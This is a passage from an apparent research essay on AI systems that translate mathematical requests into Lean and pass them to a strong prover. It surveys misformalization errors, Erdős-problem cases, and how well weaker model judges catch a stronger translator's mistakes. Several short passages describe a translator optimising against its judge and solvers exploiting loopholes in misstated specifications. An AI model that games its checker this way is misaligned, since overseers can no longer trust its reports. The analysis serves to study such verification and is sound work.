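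The firmest evidence on the translator-and-solver design is how often experts had to correct a frontier model's output. Under favourable conditions, almost a third of its formal theorem statements needed substantive repair, while experts had to correct only 15% of its formal proofs. A likely reason for the difference is that the compiler catches broken proofs but not theorem statements that misrepresent the original problem.

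### Open problems that already have statements

Open problems reverse the order in the table. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, drawn from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, chose the 68 for interest and difficulty from the 652 still open there.

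All 68 conjectures have Lean statements. Volunteers and others had already written 50 of them for Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. A machine pipeline drafted the remaining 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Five AI models then each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five and cost more than $220,000.

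So people and machines had stated every problem, while the best model could solve very few. But problems had to be fairly easy to state to be included, since a problem is eligible only if it can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Lean's own benchmark of hard proofs similarly accepts problems that mostly use existing definitions, with perhaps a page of extra setup. Axiom Prover, the leading system on Lean's ranking, has solved 264 of these problems. Much of the evidence for strong formal provers therefore comes from the part of mathematics where problems are easy to state formally.

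Adamczewski and Bloom show that 18 drafts from the pipeline were usable after an expert's review, but they don't show how often the pipeline would have been right without him.

Stating even a short problem formally can require knowledge of the subject. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. A solver that can only prove or disprove statements cannot answer a "how many" question, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced it with three conjectures, one each for the answers 5, 6 and 7. Mathematicians have ruled out every other number. A translator with a good command of Lean but no knowledge of the problem could not have chosen these three values.

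A single ambiguous word can make a problem hard to state formally. One Erdős problem uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An earlier DeepMind system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version is still open. When a problem had several possible versions, Bloom picked the one closest to its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

The 3% is also out of date as a measure of what AI can solve. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an unreleased model, whose results OpenAI published on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The solved share rose from zero to a quarter in about two months, but this progress did not make the problems harder to state.

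In that release, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions to at least 372, but only 127 of those came with formal proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Within days, about 42% of the main results had a formalization (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). These figures count whole formal proofs, so they don't isolate the difficulty of formalizing the statements. They do show the advantage of a general model that can work in ordinary mathematical prose and leave the formalizing until later. A solver that accepts only formal problems can't start until someone has formalized them. However, nothing checks a prose argument mechanically. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, after someone found a sign error (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

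### When each order holds

How easy a problem is to state formally depends mostly on whether the library already contains the definitions it needs. If it contains all of them, the statement takes a few lines, or even one, however hard the problem is to solve. A good library also helps the solver, which can cite known theorems instead of proving them again. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, succeeded mainly in fields with well-developed formal libraries, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). But even with a good library, the solver may not find a proof.

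The older a subject is, the more likely its definitions already exist. The oldest conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős dates from 1931 and is about sums of whole numbers, whose definitions settled long ago. Perfectoid spaces were seven years old when Buzzard and colleagues reported their definition, and the theorems in FORMALTCS were at most about two years old when Wang and colleagues tested models on them. Papers that recent often introduce their own notions, and Khaitan and colleagues' models also scored lowest on new definitions. Age can mislead, though. The data-structure theorem is about simple lists of zeros and ones, but its running time makes it awkward to state.

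Whether stating a problem is easier than solving it depends partly on how long the proof is relative to the definitions. If the definitions are elaborate and the proof is short, most of the work is in stating the problem. The proof that the empty space is perfectoid is an extreme case. If the proof needs an idea that nobody has had, solving is much harder. Stating also becomes a larger share of the work as solvers improve, because long proofs get easier while the translator still has to write the same statement.

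When a translator is much weaker than its solver, whether it can state the request at all therefore matters more than whether stating is easier than solving. Problems like Erdős–Straus can be far easier to state than to prove. The difficulty of the proof doesn't add to the translator's work, so the same modest model could pass such problems to a solver of any strength, provided that it gets details like the `ℚ` right. On theorems like those in FORMALTCS, smaller models lost at least as much performance at stating as at proving, and even a frontier model's drafts often needed an expert. A weak translator would fail on many of these requests, however strong the solver was.

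The solver could take over part of this work. Buzzard and colleagues proved many theorems only to make their definitions legitimate, and the solver could prove theorems of this kind. The translator could write down what each construction is supposed to be and send the proof obligations to the solver, and the kernel would check the proofs. The translator would still have to choose the definitions, which takes knowledge of the subject. FORMALTCS does not show how much the solver would help, because its stating task scores the finished statement without separating the choice of definitions from the proofs they require.

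## What happens when a strong solver is given the wrong statement?

A misformalization does more damage than a failure to formalize, because the solver may prove the wrong statement and the translator then reports success on a problem that nobody posed. When the translator cannot state a request at all, the user at least finds out. The solver cannot detect a misformalization by itself because it never receives the original request.

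Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library, which supplied most of the statements for FrontierMath Erdős, keeps a record of such mistakes. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library holds 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open research conjectures. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand and now mostly use AI tools. Reviewers who know both Lean and the subject check every contribution. Despite these checks, contributors have had to fix 291 misformalizations.

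### Where the errors come from

The paper sorts the 291 cases by where the fault lay. A *translation* error is one the formalizer made even though the source was accurate and explicit. An *underspecified* source is accurate but leaves out details that its expected readers would fill in. A *source* error is one where the informal text itself differs from what its author intended.

| Where the fault lay | Type of error | Fixed cases |
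|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a dropped hypothesis or "for every" in place of "there is" | 140 (48%) |
| Translation | Semantic, a mistake about how Lean represents something | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Syntactic, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting, a change that crept in as people repeated the problem | 15 (5%) |
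| Source | Mathematical, a mistake in the original | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation errors make up 87% of the total, and many can be avoided without deep knowledge. For example, a semantic error can come from forgetting that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. According to the paper, errors get harder to fix for someone who knows Lean but not the subject as the fault moves from the translation towards the source. Based on these figures, a modest translator with thorough training in Lean could avoid most mistakes. But the figures cover only errors that somebody noticed, and errors that take subject knowledge to see are more likely to still be in the library.

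A problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list relies on an implicit convention. Take two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of the first set plus some member of the second must be composite (not prime). An early Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards, which made it false, because when N = 1 each set is just {1}, and 1 + 1 = 2 is prime. Green meant the question for large N, as a number theorist would have assumed without being told.

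### Two errors in Lean

One semantic error was in a definition. A contributor wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 1, and wrote:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The definition requires the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. This reads like the English, but Mathlib assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, including powers that do not occur in it. Those coefficients are 0, like that of x³ in the example, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition. A solver could therefore prove any claim of the form "every polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" in a line or two, and could just as quickly refute any claim that such a polynomial exists. The correction replaces `∀ i : ℕ` with `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree`, which stops at the highest power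 that occurs.

The other example is a missing hypothesis, and here the fault lay in the source. Erdős Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. Slightly simplified and rearranged, an early Lean version was:

```
theorem erdos_728 (ε C : ℝ) (h₁ : 0 < ε) (h₂ : 0 < C) :
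    ∃ a b n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n ∧
      n + C * Real.log n < a + b ∧
      (a ! * b !) ∣ ((a + b - n)! * n !) ∧
      ε * n < a ∧ ε * n < b
```

For any positive ε and C, there should be suitable numbers with a and b above ε·n and a gap of more than C·log n. To prove this, take n = 1. Since log 1 = 0, C no longer matters. Let a be any whole number above ε, and let b = a + 1. The theorem now requires a!·(a + 1)! to divide (2a)!, which it always does. (For a = 3, 6 × 24 = 144 goes into 720 five times.) This proves the statement for every ε and C, but it doesn't show how the gap behaves as n grows, which is what the question is about.

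The corrected version considers only small ε and also requires the gap to be below C′·log n, for any C′ larger than C. At n = 1, the gap would then have to be both above 0 and below 0, so the shortcut fails. *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as its one mathematical error because the informal source had left out the same conditions. A word-for-word translation would have reproduced the mistake, and a translator could have avoided it only by judging what Erdős intended.

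*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts a case in which people made that judgement in an online discussion. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, which had started from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on Bloom's website was vague at the time, and the proof settled only one reading. Participants in the site's forum agreed on which reading was the real problem and called the proof a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and by 6 January Aristotle had formally proved that too. The two systems needed about a day to adapt after people, rather than either system, had identified the right statement.

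### Vague and mistaken sources

Aristotle solved the easier of two precise versions of Erdős Problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported to other Lean users that Aristotle had solved the problem on its own. Kevin Buzzard, who helped formalize perfectoid spaces, replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. Bloom then did so. The proof was correct, and it solved the version that Erdős, writing alone, had posed in two collections in 1997. But a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors had posed a harder version, to which the proof appeared irrelevant. Bloom judged the solved version to be about as hard as a mathematics competition problem. He thought Erdős might have had the harder problem in mind in 1997 and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation.

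*Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement also included a hypothesis that did not belong there. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, so Aristotle might have proved less than even the easier problem. But its proof happened not to use the hypothesis, so the proof still works with the hypothesis removed.

Bloom also estimated that a run on one Erdős problem takes only a few hours, but the comparison with Erdős's papers needed somebody who had read them.

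Several attempts to formalize Problem 978 in Lean showed that its informal statement needed more conditions, which led people to correct it. The problem concerns a polynomial f of degree k and asked whether infinitely many of the values f(n) are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. The new wording requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value of f. Without the last condition, 2 raised to that power could divide every value, so none would qualify and the answer would trivially be no. Informal texts often exclude such cases without mentioning them, so a translator has to recognize that a case is trivial in order to exclude it.

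Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give some idea of how often this happens. In December 2025, they ran a research agent built on Google's Gemini on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. The agent answered in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean. Human graders could reach a definite verdict on 200 promising answers and found 63 of them technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 correctly answered a different problem, often a trivial one.

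Some of the 50 came from copying mistakes or omissions, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Most came from technical terms with several accepted meanings, because nobody had told the agent which conventions the site uses. This is fairly easy to fix, so a well-briefed system would probably produce fewer than 50 in 63. The figure still shows what happens when a capable solver has to guess what a brief text means, and Feng and colleagues note that formal verification would not have helped.

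### What a stronger solver changes

If a translation drops a condition or makes a definition vacuous, the resulting statement is often much easier to prove or disprove than the original. Even a fairly weak solver will find many of these loopholes. A stronger one will also find those that take some ingenuity, and nothing steers it toward the approach the person had in mind.

The Gemini agent found a correct, nontrivial solution to Problem 75 on Bloom's list, but outside experts established only afterwards that the listed problem was the wrong one. The site had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős's own formulation was flawed. Checking for suspiciously easy solutions would not have caught the error.

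A strong solver can also expose errors in the statements it is given. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), general language models write Lean, read the compiler's messages and keep trying until a separate program accepts the proof or the budget runs out. The researchers ran this system on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures that were marked as open. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it settled eight, two of them only after the researchers had repaired the statements. It also exposed several misformalizations by producing short disproofs. One was in the formalization of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, an open question about whether a space with the same broad shape as a sphere must be a sphere. The Lean definition left out the requirement that any two points have separate surroundings (the Hausdorff condition), so it admitted pathological spaces that make the formal statement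 false.

Moalla and colleagues' audit lists other defects, and most are of an ordinary kind:

- Erdős Problem 507 is about the smallest triangle among a set of points. The Lean version used a formula for area that can be negative, and it allowed a triangle to use the same point twice.
- A problem of Green's asks for a quantity that depends on N, but the Lean version wanted one number for all N.
- In Erdős Problems 566 and 567, the Lean version counted the connections in a network where the source counts its points.
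- In a conjecture named after Lam and Litt, a denominator could be zero at the starting point.

Some statements also had a loophole in the answer. When a problem asks for a value, such as the smallest number with some property, the library leaves a blank for the solver to fill in before proving its answer correct. A solver can fill the blank with a formal expression for "the smallest number with this property", so that the proof is nearly a tautology and the person learns nothing. Moalla and colleagues did not count such results. They fixed the answer in advance where they could and otherwise excluded the problem. This removes the loophole but also rules out open-ended questions. In a translator-and-solver system, the translator would have to decide what form an informative answer takes.

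A short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture suggests that the formal statement is wrong, because everyone expects the problem to be hard. This warning sign should become less useful with a superhuman solver, since short proofs of hard problems would be normal. It is weaker still for a request that nobody has studied before, because people don't know how hard it should be. All these cases come from mathematics, but a solver should be able to exploit a misstated engineering objective in the same way.

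### Audits by proof, disproof and test

Formal Conjectures deliberately uses its solvers to check statements for errors. AlphaProof attempts new submissions before they enter the library, and it and other provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements already there. People then inspect the statements that the provers settle, and the paper reports that they primarily find misformalizations.

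In one such run, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős Problem 918. The draft asked for a certain infinite network in which every part of a given size needs *exactly* countably many colours to give connected points different colours. The solution was trivial because of the word "exactly". Erdős and Hajnal had written "at most" in 1968, but the qualification was missing from a paper Erdős published the following year. People went back to the older paper because trivial solutions had been found.

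This kind of audit catches a misstatement only if the solver can settle it. After publishing a fixed set of 100 statements (50 established research results, the rest textbook results and supporting lemmas), the library's maintainers checked each against its source, partly by hand and partly with language models. They found at least 14 unfaithful. Three were weaker than the intended claim, four could not be proved as stated, and the other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.

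Proof attempts don't help identify those seven, since they behave like ordinary problems. Even the four unprovable statements were not easy to find this way. A small version of AlphaProof made ten runs over the full set, with up to 16,000 search steps per problem, and returned no disproofs. A stronger solver might have refuted some of the four, but unless a solver finds a disproof, its failure to prove a statement could equally mean that the problem is hard.

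Another safeguard is to test a definition before any solver attempts the problem. Contributors who add a definition to the library are encouraged to prove simple facts about it, called test lemmas, which fail if the definition behaves oddly. Test lemmas and basic facts meant for reuse together make up 36% of all the statements. For the polynomials with odd coefficients, a suitable test lemma would be that 3x² + 5x + 1 qualifies, which can't be proved under the faulty definition.

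The choice of test matters, however. Another faulty definition in the library concerned groups of polynomial growth. In such a group, the number of elements reachable from the identity in n steps, where each step multiplies by one of a few chosen elements, is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The contributor required this bound for every n, including 0. One element is reachable in zero steps, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0, and if d is 0 the count can never exceed C. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group. Testing it on a finite group would not have exposed the mistake, but testing it on the integers under addition would have, because their count grows linearly.

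Test lemmas also check definitions one at a time, so they do not detect a main theorem that misuses a correct definition or lacks a hypothesis. The person who writes the tests is often the one who misunderstood the source. In the translator-and-solver design, the translator would write both the statement and the tests, so the same mistake would tend to appear in both. The solver can help by trying to prove the tests, the negation of the statement, or a few special cases with known answers. Failure to prove a test is better evidence of a mistake when the solver is strong, because a weak solver may have missed an easy proof. Choosing tests that would fail if the statement were wrong still takes knowledge of the subject.

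### How many successes are spurious?

The solver's strength affects how reliable its successes are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people make 100 requests and the translator misstates 5 of them. Of the 5 misstated versions, 3 are easy to prove and 2 are impossible to prove. Every solver proves the 3 easy ones, and these are counted as successes even though they prove the wrong statement.

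If the solver proves a share p of the 95 faithful statements, the spurious share of all its successes is

3 / (3 + 95p).

A solver that proves 10% of the faithful statements has 9.5 genuine successes on average, and 3 of its 12.5 total successes (24%) are spurious. A solver that proves 90% has 85.5 genuine successes, and 3 of its 88.5 total successes (3.4%) are spurious. Both have the same number of spurious successes, so a success from the stronger solver is more trustworthy only because that solver has more genuine ones.

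The result assumes that both solvers receive the same requests, that nobody filters the results, and that a misstatement is either easy or impossible to prove. It also assumes that disproofs do not count as successes. If they did, and the strong solver refuted the 2 impossible statements, the translator would tell two people that their conjectures were false, and the misleading share would rise to 5 in 90.5, or 5.5%.

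The calculation is less favourable for the audited set of 100 statements, because half of its 14 unfaithful statements were neither easy nor impossible. Suppose a solver proves those 7 at the same rate as the 86 faithful ones, proves all 3 weakened ones, and never proves the other 4. At a rate of 10%, it has 3.7 spurious successes on average, which is 30% of all its proofs. At 90%, it has 9.3, or 11%. The share still falls, but the number of people who receive an answer to the wrong question more than doubles. Some of them might not mind, since the paper describes the shifts in meaning as minor.

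Harder requests raise the spurious share of successes again. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the FrontierMath Erdős problems in its first attempts. With p at 3% and the first example's 3 easy misstatements, about half of all successes would be spurious. For the Gemini agent on Erdős's open problems, the observed share was 50 in 63, or 79%. People are likely to bring harder requests to a stronger solver, so p need not rise as the solver improves. The translator may also misstate harder requests more often.

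## Can a weaker model check a stronger model's translation?

A checker between the translator and the solver could stop a mistranslated request before the solver proves the wrong thing. But to compare a Lean statement with a person's words, the checker has to understand those words. If only a very strong language model can do that well, the design again depends on the kind of system it was meant to avoid. Ideally the checker would be weak too, perhaps even weaker than the translator.

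A few checks require no understanding. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had language models formalize exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, then used simple text searches to look for eleven signs of an empty statement. Among GPT-5's statements, the searches found 12 that conclude only `True` and 54 that claim only that some object exists. Such searches can't show whether a statement with real content has the right content. To check that, Lee and colleagues had at least two people review each of the 430 exercises they released, which took more labour than any other part of the project.

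### A judge that reads both texts

The usual automatic check is to give a language model the English statement and its Lean translation and ask whether they match. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the two judges whose verdicts determined a pass, to ignore any proof and compare the quantifiers, the logical structure, the hypotheses and the kinds of object involved.

To test this rule, three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, graded a random sample of 59 of Aristotle's translations without seeing the judges' grades. The rule agreed with their majority on 54 of the 59 (91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 96%). It accepted two translations that the majority rejected and rejected three that the majority accepted.

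The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations. When two agreed, the rule matched them 93% to 96% of the time, and the third reviewer matched them 80% to 98% of the time. By this measure, the two judges together are about as reliable as another reviewer with graduate training.

The majority was sometimes wrong as well. In one exercise about infinite series, the Lean version assumes `HasSum`, which for real numbers holds only if the series converges absolutely. The textbook doesn't assume absolute convergence, so the Lean theorem covers fewer series. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the translation, and only a later check in Lean revealed the mistake.

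These results offer some hope that a weaker model can check a stronger model's translations. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-5.2 produced translations that passed only 20% of the time, compared with 78% for Aristotle in this sample. Yet GPT-5.2 was one of the two judges that graded Aristotle's translations so well. Its own translations fail mostly because it gets Lean's syntax and Mathlib's names wrong, and a judge doesn't have to write either. A judge still needs to know what the names mean, what the subject's conventions are and what the person probably wanted.

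The way a judge combines its scores may matter too. LeanScorer uses a language model to score the parts of a statement separately, then merges the scores. With DeepSeek-V3, it agreed with the human majority on 45 of the same 59 translations. Since both the method and the model differ, the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the nine-case gap.

### Small errors and missing context

A judge's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model of its family. LeanScorer accepted only 5% of 2,236 translations that people had labelled as wrong. But it accepted 42% when they made 50 small changes to correct statements, such as requiring a group to be commutative when the original theorem covers all groups. LeanScorer's method of adding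 up scores probably contributes to the higher rate, because the parts that are still correct can outweigh the one that changed.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what judges notice. Its benchmark has 460 statements with the surrounding textbook material. Experts linked each phrase of the English to the matching part of the Lean and marked each link as faithful or not. A model must do the same, and its overall verdict is "unfaithful" if it marks any link as unfaithful.

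GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right about 93% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every error in only 34% of the unfaithful statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. That is good enough for rejecting bad statements but less useful for repairing them, because a translator that fixes only the errors the judge points out will often return a statement that is still wrong. Repeating the check helps little, since nearly two thirds of the errors went unnoticed in all three runs, averaged over the eight models tested.

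A second test removed the context, so that 85 of the statements could be faithful or unfaithful depending on what the textbook had said earlier. The right answer was that the material didn't settle the question, and Astra gave that answer 28% of the time, more often than any other model. When Feng, Mao and colleagues supplied the context, Astra could nearly always judge either reading correctly. Without it, Astra usually picked one reading and judged the Lean against that. People's requests also leave things out, and if the translator and the judge fill a gap with the same wrong guess, the judge will approve the result.

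### Translating back into ordinary language

In another check, a second model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original request. A person or a judge then compares the translation with the request. The person doesn't need to read Lean, which makes this check attractive for a design whose users are mostly not mathematicians.

The second model may not need to be very strong. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found language models are better at translating formal statements into English than the reverse. But a compiler can't check the English version, and a fluent model may write what the author evidently meant instead of the literal meaning of the Lean code.

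Even a perfectly literal translation back into English can hide an error. The faulty Formal Conjectures definition of polynomials with odd coefficients becomes "every coefficient of the polynomial is odd", which matches the request exactly but doesn't show that Mathlib also counts zero coefficients. Ambiguity can also remain after translating back. If the request says "density" and the Lean uses one of several kinds of density, the second model may well write "density" again.

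The second model could avoid some of this by also describing what the statement implies in particular cases, such as that 3x² + 5x + 1 does not qualify. But as with test lemmas, it has to choose the right case to try.

### Proving that two statements are equivalent

An equivalence check, like the one in FORMALTCS, tries to prove that the translation and a trusted reference statement imply each other, without using the English. The original method, BEq, used a language model with 20 billion parameters to find the two proofs. Poiroux and colleagues replaced that model with ordinary proof-search commands that run on a CPU.

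The simplest version uses a Lean command that searches for a known result to settle the goal, and restricts the command to using the other statement. BEq+ adds two more strategies. One matches the conclusions of the two statements and then tries to derive the assumptions of the first from those of the second. The other derives the conclusion of the first statement and then uses it to reach the conclusion of the second. BEq+ runs once in each direction.

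No part of BEq+ needs to understand English or any subject. In a collection of 3,752 labelled examples, it recognized 48% of the translations that people had judged correct, compared with 31% for the simplest version. It is therefore far too strict for approving single requests. It is more useful for comparing translators, since the preprint of *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that BEq+ totals over a whole benchmark correlate strongly with human judgment.

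The check also depends on a correct reference. ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, had mistakes in 118 of its Lean 4 references. A faithful translation of one of those 118 exercises would fail the check, and a translation with the same mistake as the reference would pass.

As with the FORMALTCS check, a search that can prove both statements outright will accept them as equivalent even if they are unrelated. Yu and colleagues give the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, both of which now have Lean proofs. On 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, BEq+ accepted 94% to 96%, probably because some of its commands can prove easy statements outright. On ordinary wrong translations, it made only 2 such mistakes out of 2,236, but this rose to 16 when a language model helped with the proofs. Using a superhuman solver for the proofs would make the problem much worse.

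The paper's alternative, ACE, requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. It matches up the variables, then uses Lean to try to prove that the two sets of assumptions are equivalent and that the two conclusions are equivalent. For a statement without assumptions, such as 1 + 1 = 2, it compares the two sides of the equation. ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs and none of the 50 small changes in meaning. A stronger solver lets ACE settle more cases without loosening its standard, so ACE suits the translator-and-solver design better than BEq+ does.

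The drawback is that ACE rejects many good translations. Among pairs that Yu and colleagues considered equivalent, it accepted 57% to 59% and rejected 32% outright. For instance, "every multiple of 4 is even" and "no odd number is a multiple of 4" make the same claim, but ACE counts them as different because their assumptions differ.

A new request has no reference, which rules out all these checks in their usual form. Instead, two translators could each write a statement, and the solver could try to prove the two equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of translations of the same exercise, all of which their judges had accepted. A version of BEq proved equivalence for all 46 pairs written in essentially the same way, but for only 67 of the 137 pairs written differently. Even a proof of equivalence doesn't show that the translations are right, because two models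 that misread the request in the same way will write equivalent statements.

### What a rejection or an acceptance tells

Suppose that a share e of the translations that compile are wrong. The judge misses a share m of the wrong ones, and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. Every translation then falls into one of four groups:

| | Wrong translation | Faithful translation |
|---|---|---|
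| Judge rejects | e(1 − m) | (1 − e)f |
| Judge accepts | em | (1 − e)(1 − f) |

The share of rejections that are real errors follows from the first row. It is the formula that Zhang and colleagues use:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Let m and f both be 10%. If 30% of the translations are wrong, the judge correctly rejects 27% of all translations and wrongly rejects 7%, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 1% are wrong, it correctly rejects 0.9% and wrongly rejects 9.9%, so only 8% of its rejections are right. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer wrong translations to catch. With these values of m and f, most rejections are mistakes once e falls below 10%.

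A translator-and-solver system depends more on the second row, because the accepted statements go to the solver. The share of them that are wrong is

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

This is 4.5% when e is 30%, and 0.1% when e is 1%. So even a judge whose rejections are mostly wrong can improve a good translator, as long as m is low.

The 30% example is close to a real case. For the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools, reviewers found 54 errors among the 67 rejected statements, and one reviewer found 3 errors in a random sample of 70 accepted ones. If the sample's error rate holds for all 131 accepted statements, there are about 60 errors in the 198 compiling translations, or 30%, and m and f are both around 9%. The estimate of m rests on only three errors, so anything from 4% to a little over 20% would fit the sample.

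The best evidence on whether a weaker model can check stronger translators comes from GPT-5.2, which graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and rejected 54 of the 432 that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 then examined each rejection using Lean, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to flawed textbook statements, and 7 to both a GPT-5.2 mistake and a flawed statement. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and the same procedure missed about one error in six on statements that people had labelled. Even so, anyone relying on GPT-5.2 would have to go through 13 or 14 rejections to find each translation error.

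GPT-5.2 often rejected correct statements because they were written in an unusual way. When the two models produced the same text, it once gave one a 10 and the other a 2. Its more worrying errors were on exercises that were false as written. In three cases, Opus 5.5 added an assumption that made the exercise true, such as that neither of two spaces is empty. GPT-5.2 rejected these corrections and gave a 10 to Astra's literal, false versions. A translator that rewrites its statements until such a judge approves could undo its own corrections.

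### How the miss rate can rise

The low figure of 0.1% assumes that the judge misses the same share of a strong translator's errors as of a weak one's. Nobody reviewed the 378 translations by Astra and Opus 5.5 that GPT-5.2 accepted, so its miss rate for these models is unknown. If the count of 4 caught errors is correct, a miss rate of 10% would imply fewer than one further error among the accepted translations, 50% would imply 4, and 90% would imply 36, or nearly one in ten. So when a judge finds few real errors, either the translator made few or the judge missed most of them.

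There is good reason to expect m to rise as translators improve. Suppose a judge catches every dropped hypothesis, misses every mistake about Mathlib's conventions, and rejects 10% of faithful statements. Suppose also that a translator gets 30% of its statements wrong, 27% by dropping a hypothesis and 3% by misreading a convention. The judge then misses a tenth of the errors, and 4.5% of the statements it accepts are wrong.

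Suppose a better translator stops dropping hypotheses. Its error rate falls to 3%, but the judge can't detect any of the remaining errors, so m is 100%. Of the statements the judge accepts, 3.3% are wrong; if m had stayed at 10%, the figure would have been 0.3%. The translator makes a tenth as many errors as before, but only slightly fewer reach the user. Every rejection is now mistaken, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's rejections were too. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 has such a blind spot, because a very accurate translator would produce the same pattern.

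A second judge reduces m only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Two judges that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, and 10% if they always missed the same errors. Requiring both to approve also rejects more faithful statements. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of them, the two together would reject 19% if their wrong rejections were independent.

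Adding Gemini as a second judge changed few verdicts in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Most of those were presumably faithful, so some overlap is expected. But in the human-reviewed sample of 72 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, Gemini rejected two faithful statements and accepted all three that were wrong. Three errors are too few to measure how strongly the judges' mistakes are correlated, but they show why approval by models from two companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

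The judge and the translator can also miss the same errors, particularly if they learned Lean from the same material. Still, using the same model in both roles doesn't always fail. The GPT-5.2 agent misstated the exercise about groups of matrices because it overlooked Mathlib's convention for inverses. As a judge, GPT-5.2 gave that statement only a 6, while Gemini and one of the human reviewers gave it a 10.

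Training can make the correlation worse. If developers reward a translator whenever a judge approves its output, training discourages the errors that the judge detects but not the ones it misses. It may even make the translator more likely to produce misleading statements that the judge approves. A judge that helped train a translator is therefore a poor choice for checking its work afterwards.

### Trained critics

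Specialized training helped small translators a great deal, so it might also produce small, capable judges. FormalAlign trains a model to measure how well an English statement and a Lean statement match. CriticLean (2025) trains a critic to assess whether a formalization keeps the original meaning, and uses it to guide a translator's training. FormalRx (2026) tries to classify, locate and correct each error.

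A critic of this kind could learn Mathlib's conventions without becoming a strong general model, as the design requires. But it can learn only from errors that somebody has already found, and those are the errors that better translators are most likely to have stopped making. Zhang and colleagues cite research on trained judges in general, which found that the judges lose accuracy on output from models newer than those they trained on. Developers would have to find and label new errors for each new translator, which would require a better checker than the critic.

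The labels are disputed as well. Yu and colleagues rechecked 1,127 pairs of Lean statements that Poiroux and colleagues had labelled as equivalent and disagreed with the label on 340 of them. In one disputed pair, the reference covers the natural numbers and the translation covers all integers. Whether that counts as an error depends on how much freedom a translator should have to generalize. A critic will learn the standard used in its labels, and the person making the request may want a different one.

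### Objections that Lean can check

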